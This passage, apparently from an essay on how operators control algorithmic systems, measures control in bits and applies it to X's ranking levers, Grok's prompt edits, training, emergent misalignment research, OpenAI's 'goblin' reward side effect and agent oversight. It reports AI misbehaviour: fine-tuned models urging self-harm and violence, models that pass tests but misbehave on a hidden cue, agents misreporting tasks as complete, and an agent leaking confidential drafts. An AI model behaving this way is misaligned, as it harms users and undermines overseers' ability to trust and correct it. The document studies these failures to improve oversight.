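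The hat on the C means that somebody sets the lever instead of recording its position. Suppose engineers tend to raise the comment weight before elections, when people quarrel more anyway. High weights and quarrels would then go together in the records even if the weight had no effect. Setting the weight at random removes this false connection.

Three invented levers show how the measure behaves. In each case the operator uses all the settings equally often.

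| Lever | H(E) | H(E given C) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-way dial that always works | 3 | 0 | 3 bits |
| Two-way switch that works 90% of the time, and otherwise does the opposite | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| Eight-way dial that hits its target half the time, and otherwise lands evenly on the other seven outcomes | 3 | 2.40 | 0.60 bits |

The perfect dial leaves no uncertainty, so it keeps all 3 bits. The switch leaves as much uncertainty as a coin that comes up heads 90% of the time, which is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits. The unreliable dial leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it hit its target. In the half of cases where it missed, there are another log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty about where it landed. The total is 1 + 0.5 × 2.81 ≈ 2.40 bits.

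The unreliable dial has four times as many settings as the switch but gives only 0.07 bits more control. A switch that always worked would give 1 bit, much more than the dial. To match that switch, the dial would have to hit its target about 63% of the time. An operator with hundreds of settings may therefore have very little control if most of them do roughly the same thing or do something different each time.

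The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. Suppose the dial still misses half the time, but every miss lands on the next station up. The listener now knows the dial will land on either the chosen station or the one above it, so only 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the dial's specificity rises to 2 bits.

### Wired backwards

A switch that always does the opposite of its label still has a specificity of 1 bit, because its setting completely determines the outcome. For the same reason, a switch that works 10% of the time has the same specificity as one that works 90% of the time, 0.53 bits. The formula measures how reliably settings and outcomes go together, regardless of who knows how they are related.

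An operator needs to know what each setting of a control does. If a radio's switch is backwards and nobody has told her, she will turn the radio off whenever she wants music. She can discover this by trying the switch once, but discovering what a ranking weight does takes an experiment on perhaps a million impressions, and the answer may change when the model retrains. Specificity is therefore better read as a measure of the control a well-informed operator could have than of the control a particular operator has.

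### What the number leaves out

Griffiths and colleagues point out that specificity isn't well defined until someone assigns a probability to each setting. A perfect emergency stop that an operator leaves alone 99% of the time has 1 bit of specificity if both positions are treated as equally likely, but only 0.08 bits if they are weighted by actual use. Philosophers of biology disagree about which weighting to choose. Some proposals count only the variation that actually occurs, others the variation that is biologically normal, and others all the variation that could occur.

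Which of an operator's settings we count should depend on the question. To find out what a firm could do, we should count every setting it can use, as Hardt and colleagues do in measuring performative power. To find out how much of last year's variation in the feed came from the firm's decisions, we should count the settings it actually used. A firm that never changed a setting will score zero on the second count, but that is no defence against a complaint that it should have changed it.

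The result also depends on how we group the outcomes. Suppose four of the perfect dial's eight stations play music and four broadcast talk. With the same radio, a listener who cares only whether she gets music or talk has 1 bit of control, and one who cares only whether she gets the single news station has 0.54 bits. A platform can exploit this by describing outcomes finely to advertisers, which makes its control look greater, and coarsely to regulators, which makes it look smaller.

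The most serious limitation is that bits don't measure how much an outcome matters. A perfect switch between two shades of blue for a button has 1 bit, and so does a perfect switch that stops a benefits system from sending out false debts. Bits also don't measure the distance between outcomes. A volume dial that misses half the time has 2 bits whether the misses are always one notch too loud or always four notches too loud, though the larger error is worse.

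The measure is still useful, but it captures only part of how much control there is, and it requires a stated list of settings and outcomes. Performative power has roughly the opposite strengths, since it measures how far people move but not whether the firm can choose where they end up.

### Refinements

Griffiths and colleagues' formula measures how finely a lever controls its effects, but it can miss whether each setting has a different effect. Suppose a control panel has four buttons, two that give a chronological feed and two that give an engagement feed. The panel has 1 bit of specificity, the same as a switch with one position for each feed, because the button determines which of the two feeds appears. But someone who sees the feed can't tell which of its two buttons the engineer pressed.

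*On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* therefore uses a second measure, the variation of information. It adds the uncertainty about the outcome given the lever setting to the uncertainty about the setting given the outcome: H(E | Ĉ) + H(Ĉ | E). It is 0 for the two-way switch and 1 bit for the panel. To compare levers of different sizes, we can divide it by the total uncertainty about lever and outcome together, which gives 0 for a perfect one-to-one match and 1 for no connection. The 90% switch then scores 0.64 and the unreliable dial 0.89, so the dial is much further from a one-to-one match even though it has slightly more bits.

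The distinction in that paper's title, between permissive and instructive causes, comes from the study of embryos. A permissive cause releases a process that is ready to run, and an instructive cause determines which way it goes. The radio's on/off switch is permissive and its dial is instructive, because the dial gives 3 bits of control when the radio is on and none when it is off.

In many firms, one person proposes a change and another approves or rejects it, and comparing the bits of specificity each has doesn't show who is in charge. Suppose an engineer proposes one of eight new comment weights, and an executive either approves it or keeps the old one. If the executive approves half the proposals, the engineer's choice has 1.5 bits of specificity for the weight that users get, and the executive's has 1. By that measure the engineer has more control, but the executive could reduce her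 1.5 bits to zero by rejecting every proposal. If she had only four weights to choose from, they would tie at 1 bit each, and he could still reduce hers to zero.

Another refinement is to describe the lever at the right level of detail. Philosophers call a cause proportional to its effect when the description of the cause includes what makes a difference to the effect and leaves out what doesn't. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, "the target was scarlet" is too narrow an explanation and "the target was coloured" is too broad. Critics have called proportionality ill-defined. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) draws on the work on specificity to define it with information theory.

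In the invented feed, the cousin's photograph and the election post tie at a comment weight of 2.5. For the order of these two posts, the dial therefore acts as a switch, whether it has four settings or four thousand, and the proportional description of the cause is "above or below 2.5". Other pairs of posts tie at other weights, so across millions of feeds the same dial gives an engineer fine control over how many argumentative posts come first.

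### A boost for one account

Elon Musk's companies have used several kinds of lever in public, or at least under close observation. Nobody outside the companies has the data to calculate a specificity for any of them, and a handful of episodes would be too few anyway. If someone tried a lever with eight settings 200 times and it had no effect, chance patterns in the results would still typically make its specificity look like about 0.2 bits. Outsiders can still compare how the levers work and what happened when somebody used them.

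Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that his engineers had multiplied the scores of his posts by 1,000 after one drew fewer views than a post by President Biden. Many users found their feeds full of his posts. Musk said the reports of an abnormal boost were incorrect and cited his own figures for likes and views. De Seta and Friedman (2025) wrote in *Algorithms Don't Make the Rules* that he had repeatedly altered the recommender to increase his reach. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* describes this more safely, as a criticism people have made of him.

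If Platformer's account is right, the lever was very well targeted in one respect, since it picked out a single author among hundreds of millions. It could also have allowed fine control over how high that author's posts ranked. Suppose the other posts in a feed score between 200 and 400 and Musk's latest scores 50. A multiplier of 5 lifts it to 250, which places it among the other posts. Multipliers of 10 and 1,000 lift it to 500 and 50,000, and both put it first. Adjusting the multiplier between 4 and 8 can therefore move the post up or down the feed, but every setting above 8 has the same result. With a factor of 1,000, the operator could only have chosen whether to put the post first or leave it unboosted.

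The boost would also have left less room at the top of the feed for every other author, which makes it less well targeted than it looks from its effect on Musk's posts alone.

The parts of its recommender that Twitter released in the spring of 2023 included a smaller multiplier for paying subscribers. It could double an author's score among people who didn't follow him and quadruple it among those who did, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an analysis from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. This multiplier is less selective than a boost for one man because it raises every subscriber's score, but its smaller factors are less likely to outweigh everything else in the ranking.

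The same release contained code that counted how often the site served posts by particular groups of users. Twitter soon removed it from the public repository. The code didn't change which posts were served, but an operator needs such counts to set a boost precisely, and an outsider needs them to check what the boost did. We can't tell from the removal whether Twitter stopped counting.

### Grok's instructions

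Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X. As with ChatGPT, its operators can change its behaviour within minutes by editing the system prompt, without retraining the model, which has side effects of its own.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including some about baseball. xAI said somebody had modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this broke its internal policies, and promised to publish Grok's prompts and monitor its answers around the clock.

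The edit apparently did change what Grok wrote about South Africa, but Grok also raised the subject in unrelated conversations. The edit was therefore fairly effective at controlling the content of the replies, but very poor at controlling when Grok gave them. The person who made the edit was an operator only in a limited sense because, by xAI's account, they had the access to change the prompt but not the permission.

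In a worse episode on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic material. xAI apologised and traced the behaviour to an update that had gone live at around 11 the night before and stayed active for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to keep replies engaging, and to reflect the tone of the post being answered. Grok therefore responded to hateful threads with more hate.

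xAI says it found the responsible lines through "ablations", which means removing parts of the prompt and seeing what changes. This is a small version of the experiment that the specificity formula assumes, in which somebody sets the cause and records the effect. The company did the experiment after the launch, though. De Seta and Friedman claim that companies know very well what effects their algorithms are likely to have. That may be true of a multiplier of 1,000, but it is hard to believe of the July prompt, since xAI had to investigate its own instructions to find out which ones were causing the trouble.

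Prompts can sometimes steer precisely. An instruction to answer in French, for example, usually produces French. Engineers can also write a practically unlimited number of different instructions, and if we counted all of them, a prompt might well have more bits than any ranking weight. Instructions about tone and politics are different because they affect almost every conversation and their results depend on what users have just said.

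### What X took out of its ranker

In January 2026 Musk promised to publish the code that recommends posts and adverts on X, and to do so again every four weeks with notes on the changes. X published the first version on 20 January (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). In the notes to its May version, X (2026) states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A model adapted from Grok now uses each user's past likes, replies and shares to predict what they will do.

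Removing features and heuristics from a ranker doesn't necessarily mean that engineers give up most of their settings. A feature is an input to the model, such as a count of how often one user answers another. If the ranker already learned how much each feature should count, removing one takes away an input that engineers could add, withhold or redefine, but not a weight that they had been setting by hand. A heuristic is a rule that somebody wrote, so removing one usually does take away a setting.

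X's own description also lists many settings that remain. The model estimates the probabilities of fifteen actions, from liking a post to reporting it, and the final score is:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

This is the running example's formula with more terms. Actions such as sharing have positive weights, and blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. One rule then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, and another adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Separate filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that X classes as spam or gore. People still choose the weights, rules and filters.

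The weights are easier to use because the model is designed to process each candidate post with the user's history but without the other candidates, so a post's predicted probabilities don't depend on what else is in the batch. If an engineer doubles the weight on replies, she can calculate the change in each post's weighted score from numbers she already has.

An engineer can make replies count for less in a ranking formula, but no weight in the formula stands for quarrels, politics or posts from close friends. If she wants fewer quarrels, she has to retrain the model, write a new rule, or lower the reply weight, which also means losing friendly conversations. The fewer separate weights a ranker has, the less precisely its operators can target their changes, however finely they can adjust each one.

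The May notes gave no values for the weights. The 13 August release included them and was 10 to 15 times larger, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers could exploit them. These may include some of its most precise controls, since a label on one post can limit who sees it without affecting anything else. X also launched a trial page where some users can look up the labels on their own accounts and posts.

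Published weights can also go out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms often adjust them, and that Twitter had changed its 2023 file once by the time of writing.

### Ranking the levers

| Lever | What the operator can set | Where it is precise | Where it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action weights on X | Fifteen numbers, each by small steps | The mix of posts across many feeds | Topics, and what any one user sees |
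| Multiplier for Musk's posts, as reported | One number for one author | Whose posts rise | How far they rise, at a factor of 1,000 |
| Grok's prompt, as changed in May and July 2025 | Sentences about politics and tone | Roughly what Grok says | When it says it, and what else changes |

The action weights allow the finest steering, because an engineer can move them a little, test the result and move them again. The reported multiplier ranks second, because its many possible settings worked almost like a switch. The two sets of Grok edits rank last. They behaved more like the dial that misses half the time, and nobody at xAI seems to have known in advance what the misses would produce.

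On targeting, the multiplier moves ahead of the weights, because a boost for one author is narrower than a weight that applies to everyone. The Grok edits still rank last. This ranking is based on three episodes and a software release, and X hasn't published experiments on how its weights affect users, so the order of the first two is open to dispute. The evidence for the last place is stronger, because xAI itself has described effects it did not intend.

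Outsiders may soon be able to improve on this for the weights. X's May release came with a small trained model that anyone can run, and before the August release outside researchers trained and ran the ranking model, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). With a sample of posts, outsiders could set each weight at random thousands of times, record which posts come first, and calculate the specificity in bits.

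That would measure how finely the weights control the order of posts in the published system. The result would apply to the feeds people see only if X runs the same code with the same weights. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk said in July he would invite independent reviewers to check this. Even if the code and weights matched perfectly, the measurement would leave out users' reactions. X can measure those by experimenting on its own feeds, but researchers with a copy of the code cannot.

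## Control through training and environment

xAI could change Grok's replies within minutes by editing its prompt, but only because earlier training had produced a model that follows prompts. Training shapes nearly everything a language model does, although nobody involved in it chooses the individual replies that users later get.

In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske (2004) distinguishes two kinds of cause that fit these two stages. A triggering cause sets off an effect, and a structuring cause is what made the system respond to the trigger in that way. When a cursor moves across a screen, the mouse's movement is the triggering cause, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes.

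Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains the distinction between triggering and structuring causes with a thermostat that turns on a heater when the temperature falls below 68°F. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the work of the person who connected the thermostat to the heater, which explains why the fall in temperature turns on the heater and not a washing machine.

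For a chatbot, the user's message triggers the reply and training is a structuring cause. Unlike a thermostat, though, a trained model doesn't link one trigger to one effect. Ludwig makes a similar point about people when he criticises Dretske's theory of belief. Someone who believes you have insulted him may hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. Similarly, rewarding a playful answer to one question can change a model's answers to many others, in ways that depend on what else the model has learned.

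A person can also structure a system without controlling it. An electrician who connected a thermostat ten years ago is part of the reason it still heats the house, but he doesn't control the heating now. The owner does, because she can turn the dial or have the thermostat rewired. Similarly, a designer who trains a model and gives it away has shaped what it does but can no longer correct it.

### Steering without managing the details

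Clark (2008), in *The Active Body*, compares two ways of building a walking robot. Honda's Asimo controlled the angle of each joint precisely and used about 3.2 units of energy to carry a unit of weight a unit of distance. Humans use about 0.2, because the build of our legs produces much of the movement. A robot that uses the natural swing of its legs has roughly matched the human figure.

Some toys walk down a slight slope without a motor or controller because of how their makers shaped and weighted them. The Toddler robot uses the same principle with a little added power. It has learned to change speed, walk backwards and cope with bricks and carpet.

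Clark calls this *ecological control*. The controller reaches its goals by using robust, reliable sources of order in its body or surroundings instead of managing every detail.

In *Soft selves and ecological control*, Clark (2007) argues that a system is not "out of control" just because its controller leaves the work of walking to the legs. The robots support this view. Once the toy is on the slope, it walks the same way whatever anyone wants. Toddler relies on its legs just as heavily, but its controller can still make it go faster or backwards.

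A better objection is that a controller may rely on something without knowing it, and lose control when that thing changes. Clark describes a running robot called Puppy, whose aluminium feet slipped slightly on most surfaces. When rubber pads reduced the slipping, Puppy began to fall over, because the slipping had been keeping it stable. Similarly, in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, new training signals apparently weakened an older one that had been limiting flattery.

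Chin and colleagues cite Sven Nyholm's view that control can be direct or indirect, and robust or not. Indirect control can therefore be robust if the processes it relies on are robust. Engineers know quite well how a leg of a given weight will swing, but much less about how a language model will generalize from its training to new situations. Training is therefore ecological control in Clark's sense only where that generalization is reliable.

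### The training loop

Designers train a model with a program called an optimiser, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output.

| Step | What the designer selects | What the optimiser settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose data | Example answers, or tasks for the model to attempt | Which patterns in the data the model picks up |
| 2. Choose an objective or reward | What counts as a good answer, and how much | Which ways of scoring well the model finds |
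| 3. Choose a test environment | The prompts, tools and situations in which to try the model | How the model behaves in situations the tests leave out |
| 4. Run the optimiser | The starting model, the step size and the length of the run | The value of every parameter |
| 5. Inspect behaviour | What to measure, and what counts as a fault | Nothing |
| 6. Adjust | Which of the earlier choices to change | A new set of values |

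When the data are example answers, the objective is usually to make those answers more probable. If the model gives the next word of an example a probability p, its loss on that word is −ln(p). The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. The optimiser then repeats one small step many times:

θ(new) = θ − η × ∇L(θ)

θ stands for all the parameters, L for the average loss and η for the step size, or learning rate. ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the optimiser moves the opposite way. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the optimiser makes the ones with high rewards more likely.

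A toy model with two parameters shows how much this can leave open:

tendency to give a harmful answer = a × code + b × request

Suppose a model's harmfulness is a × code + b × request, where "code" is 1 if the user asks for code and 0 otherwise, and "request" is 1 for every message. If a designer trains the model only on coding requests, with harmful answers as the target, the loss is (a + b − 1)², so any a and b that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. The model is harmful only on coding requests if a = 1 and b = 0, but on all requests if a = 0 and b = 1.

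If both parameters start at zero, the optimiser raises them equally and stops at 0.5 each. The model then has a harmful tendency of 0.5 when asked about dinner, although no training example mentioned dinner. The designer's data determined the sum of the parameters, while the optimiser and the starting point determined the split. She could correct this by adding an equal number of harmless answers to other requests. The loss would then be (a + b − 1)² + b², which is zero only when a = 1 and b = 0. In a real model, however, she may not know which examples to add.

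### When narrow training spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a real case of this sort, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned several finished language models (trained them further) on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-4o answers telling users to electrocute themselves, recommending violence to anyone who needed money fast, and arguing for wiping out the human race.

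*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. It did not appear when the training code was secure. It also did not appear when the code was insecure but framed as educational, so the flaws in the code can't be the whole explanation.

The original test used only eight questions, and the measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions, who judges the answers and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues designed a more careful test. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models, and tested them on up to 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, because it isn't surprising that a model trained to give bad medical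 advice does so when tested.

For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, which is strong evidence that the bad answers caused the misalignment, rather than fine-tuning itself. But they trained each combination only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

They also found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, so a designer who knows only the overall rate may not know whether her model has become more deceptive or more abusive.

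*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the spread of misalignment is predictable. Before fine-tuning, Li, Dai and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the centre of the training data in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the models gave worse answers to the nearer prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and "evilness" was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

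A designer can use this to decide where to look for problems, but the result has limits. The −0.73 comes from the layer of each model that gave the best result, although the pattern held across many layers. Another language model assigned the scores, and its ratings had a correlation of only about 0.6 with those of human readers. A ranking of prompts also doesn't show how much harm the training will do overall.

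Li and colleagues also changed the format of some datasets while keeping their content the same. Data expressing unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, produced about half as much misalignment on average when written as computer functions as when written as ordinary advice or chat. Format is therefore another setting that designers control.

Repairs are less predictable. Researchers can sometimes reduce misalignment by finding a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with bad answers and removing it. But when Li and colleagues found such a direction in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse. Domingues and colleagues write that some attempts at prevention only hide the problem, leaving models that pass the standard tests but misbehave when the context contains a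 particular cue.

In the toy model, harmful behaviour confined to code fitted the data as well as harmful behaviour everywhere. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes a search for an equivalent in real models. The researchers varied the learning schedule, hoping to produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong examples. Such models may still exist, but adjusting the optimiser looks less promising than changing the data.

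In the control experiments on emergent misalignment, whether a model became broadly misaligned depended on the answers its designers chose for training, and better answers would have prevented it. These results suggest that emergent misalignment doesn't prove that developers lack control of their models, though it is often taken as proof. The first experimenters didn't know that the outcome depended on the training answers. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on harmful answers today has much less excuse, because this is now known.

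### A character that held

The effects of training can also spread in the direction a designer wants. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tried to give AI assistants a chosen character. They used Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the training, along with artificially generated introspective text. They assessed the resulting character by studying the preferences revealed by the model's choices.

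They compared this with shaping character without retraining, either through a system prompt or through activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity as it runs. The trained character held up better against prompts designed to disrupt it, and the trained model's replies were more coherent and realistic.

This is decent evidence that designers can train a broad disposition on purpose, and that training is harder to dislodge than the alternatives, though users may still be able to dislodge it. Further training can also undo a character, as when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code after it had been extensively trained to be helpful and harmless. A trained character may therefore withstand users' prompts but change when an operator fine-tunes the model on a bad dataset.

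### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a smaller accident in ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in its replies, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase didn't look especially alarming, but a few months later GPT-5.4 was using the words even more.

Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. It accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as elsewhere. The prompt for this personality asked for playful language, but that explained only part of the pattern. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and found that in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin".

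OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in use. Yet as mentions of goblins became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop contributed to the spread. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures, and the model produced more answers like these. Engineers then used some of the model's answers as examples for further training, which reinforced the pattern. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also spread, although most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

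In March OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy option, but it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Removing the original cause didn't remove its effects, just as people on X kept following accounts after they left the algorithmic feed. OpenAI had to add an instruction against goblins to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

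OpenAI's designers got the playful style they wanted, so they had considerable control over the model's tone. At first they had no such control over its mentions of goblins, because they didn't know that the reward they had set favoured them. This account comes from OpenAI, but it doesn't flatter the company, and the comparison of answers to the same tasks is good evidence that the reward was at least part of the cause.

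### Rules set before the agent acts

Most firms that use an AI agent can't retrain the model behind it, but they can shape the conditions in which the agent works. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. They start from Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automated machines, in which the supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. The more an agent does on its own, the harder it is to monitor without losing the benefit of delegation, so more of the supervisor's work has to happen before and after the agent acts.

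The supervisor's written terms include *escalation triggers*, the conditions under which the agent must call her in. These might be uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes or a worrying pattern across many actions. Three things can make the agent keep to her terms: training that makes it responsive to them, restrictions built into the software, and outside safeguards such as a monitor that stops the agent.

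In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, the research leader's correspondence agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to somebody who asked for it. It does this half a dozen times in separate exchanges, each time with a good reason, and confidential work ends up circulating widely. A rule to ask her before sending a manuscript to a third person would apply in these cases, but a trigger that checks only whether the agent is unsure about a message would never go off.

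Baum and colleagues identify four points at which oversight in advance can fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | With the manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The person in charge leaves out something that matters | She writes no rule about how widely drafts may circulate |
| Translation | The software can't turn her terms into a form the agent can use | It reduces her rule to a ban on the word "confidential" |
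| Compliance | The agent has the rule but doesn't keep to it | It sends the draft to a third person without asking |
| Inspection | Nobody effectively checks what it did against her terms | She skips the logs, or they are too long for anyone to read |

The research leader must fix specification failures, and the provider must fix translation and compliance failures. An inspection failure is the research leader's to fix if she could have looked but didn't, and the provider's if she couldn't look. Baum and colleagues cite a study that found agents in live use reporting tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. An inspector who read only the agents' reports would miss such failures.

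Delegating to a human assistant is easier because a manager can ask whether the assistant understands why a rule matters and correct them if they don't. Managers can't count on being able to do this with an AI agent. Written rules also depend on training, since a model has to be disposed to follow them, and a rule that the agent may ignore gives the person who wrote it very little control. Baum and colleagues conclude that if current systems can't support proper oversight of a high-risk agent, firms should delay using it instead of accepting a lower standard.

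### When shaping is guidance control

The following conditions adapt Fischer and Ravizza's theory to indirect shaping. An operator has guidance control of a type of behaviour if she:

1. chose the data, reward or rules for reasons that took this type of behaviour into account;
2. knows roughly how those choices affect it, including in situations that the training didn't cover;
3. checks how the system behaves in use;
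4. can correct the behaviour in time, and would do so if she saw good reason to.

The mechanism that must respond to reasons is the whole loop of people and software. A model with fixed parameters may keep producing goblins indefinitely, but the loop responds if somebody notices them, sees a reason to object and changes the training. The operator doesn't have to predict individual replies or know how training produces its effects, much as breeders could change animals without understanding inheritance.

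A side effect can meet the first condition once the engineer knows about it. If OpenAI had found the cause of the goblins and kept the reward, it would have been choosing both the playfulness and the goblins.

Chin and colleagues would also require requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of a goal. This is part of being able to correct the behaviour. OpenAI could drop a reward, filter data, retire a personality and edit a prompt. A firm that could only withdraw the model would have had to do so or put up with the goblins.

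| Behaviour | Took it into account | Knew the effect | Checked | Could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character in Maiya and colleagues' models | Yes | Yes, within their tests | Yes, in tests | Yes |
| Broad misalignment in the first insecure-code models | No | No | Yes | Yes, by changing the data |
| Goblins after GPT-5.1 | No | No | Yes, but not the cause | Only the symptoms |
| Goblins once OpenAI knew the cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but late for GPT-5.5 |

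Maiya and colleagues had guidance control over the character they trained, at least in the conditions they tested. The researchers who ran the first insecure-code experiments did not have guidance control over the broad misalignment, which was discovered by accident, according to Li and colleagues. Researchers who now produce misalignment deliberately to study it control whether it appears, but have less control over the form it takes. OpenAI gained guidance control over the goblins partway through, when it traced them to the reward.

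Whether the research leader has control depends on the type of behaviour. If her agent reliably asks before it shares a draft, she controls that behaviour even though she reads few of its messages. But if she never thought about how widely drafts might circulate, she doesn't control their circulation until an inspection reveals the pattern, after drafts have already been sent to other people.

Failing to meet a condition doesn't always excuse an operator. The first researchers to fine-tune a model on insecure code could hardly have known what to test for. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmful answers in late 2026, and tests it only on the task it was trained for, also doesn't know how the training affects the model's other behaviour. But others have since published both the warning and the tests, so the company could easily have found out.

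## Selective breeding: steering without knowing the mechanism

A developer who trains a language model can't trace how her data changes its billions of parameters. Animal and plant breeders worked in similar ignorance for thousands of years. They knew that offspring resemble their parents, but they didn't know about the genes that explain why. Darwin notes in *The Origin of Species* that an ancient Chinese encyclopaedia states the principle of selection and that Roman writers gave explicit rules for it.

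### Two ways to change a breed

Darwin distinguished two ways people change a breed. In methodical selection, a breeder has a standard in mind and mates the animals that come closest to it. In unconscious selection, people change a breed without intending to. For example, a man who keeps pointers gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those. If enough owners do this for long enough, the breed changes.

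Darwin also describes two flocks of Leicester sheep that their owners, Buckley and Burgess, had bred from the same original stock for over fifty years. No one suspected either owner of mixing in other sheep, but the flocks came to look like different varieties.

The pointer owner controls which of his dogs mate and, to some extent, how well the next litter hunts. He doesn't control what happens to pointers over a century, because he has no target for the breed and wouldn't notice it changing. One owner's choices also have little effect on a whole breed.

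Buckley and Burgess are a harder case, because each man's choices did shape his whole flock. Either could probably have kept his sheep closer to the original type if he had compared them with that type every few years. They had the means to control how their flocks looked, but didn't use them. A methodical breeder makes that comparison in every generation and changes which animals to breed if they are moving away from the standard.

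### The breeder's equation

Geneticists later worked out how much a breeder can expect from one generation of selection:

R = h² × S

- **S, the selection differential,** is how far the chosen parents' average is above the average of the herd they came from.
- **h², the heritability,** is the share of the variation in the herd that comes from genetic differences of the kind parents reliably pass on. It runs from 0 to 1.
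- **R, the response,** is how far the offspring's average is above the herd's old average.

Suppose a farmer breeds from parents whose milk yield is 500 kg a year above the herd's average, and the heritability is 0.3. Their daughters should average about 0.3 × 500 = 150 kg above the old average. The other 350 kg came from things the parents don't reliably pass on, such as good feed, luck and favourable combinations of genes that break up in the next generation.

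Bulls give no milk, so the farmer has to judge them by their female relatives. If she selects only the cows and mates them with average bulls, S falls to 250 kg and the expected gain to 75 kg.

The farmer can use the equation without knowing anything about genes. If she breeds from parents 500 kg above average and their daughters are 150 kg above average, she can estimate the heritability as 150/500 = 0.3. She can then use that estimate to predict the next generation, much as the operator of a chaotic system can work from past measurements.

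The prediction is for the daughters' average, so any one daughter may give less milk than her mother. The heritability also applies only to a particular herd in particular conditions, and it can fall as selection uses up the genetic variation. In a herd of clones it would be zero, and breeding from the best cows would not raise the yield. So a breeder's control over a trait depends on how much inherited variation her animals have.

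### What comes along with the milk

Selecting for one trait often changes others, because the same genes affect both or because the genes lie close together on a chromosome. Geneticists call this a correlated response:

change in B = r × (R / σ_A) × σ_B

A is the trait the breeder selects for, and B is the other trait. R is the response in A. σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the animals' inherited values for A and B. The genetic correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely those values vary together.

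In an invented example, A is milk yield and B is the number of days a cow takes to conceive after calving. σ_A is 500 kg, σ_B is 10 days and r is 0.5. A gain of 150 kg of milk then adds 0.5 × (150/500) × 10 = 1.5 days to B. The farmer would hardly notice this in one generation, but after ten similar generations her cows would take 15 days longer to conceive.

She can prevent this by selecting for both traits, but milk yield will then improve more slowly. If she could see every animal's inherited values, holding conception time steady would leave her with √(1 − r²) of the milk gain otherwise possible, where r is the correlation between the two traits. With a correlation of 0.5 she loses about 13% of the gain, and with 0.9 about 56%. With a correlation of 1 she can't increase milk at all without also slowing conception.

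### The tame foxes

In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known experiment on correlated responses in the Soviet Union. He started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, and bred from those that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into their cage. In the usual account, ten generations of selecting wild foxes for tameness alone produced animals that craved human attention and also had floppy ears, curled tails and patches of white fur. Many biologists took this as proof of a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that appears when people select for tameness.

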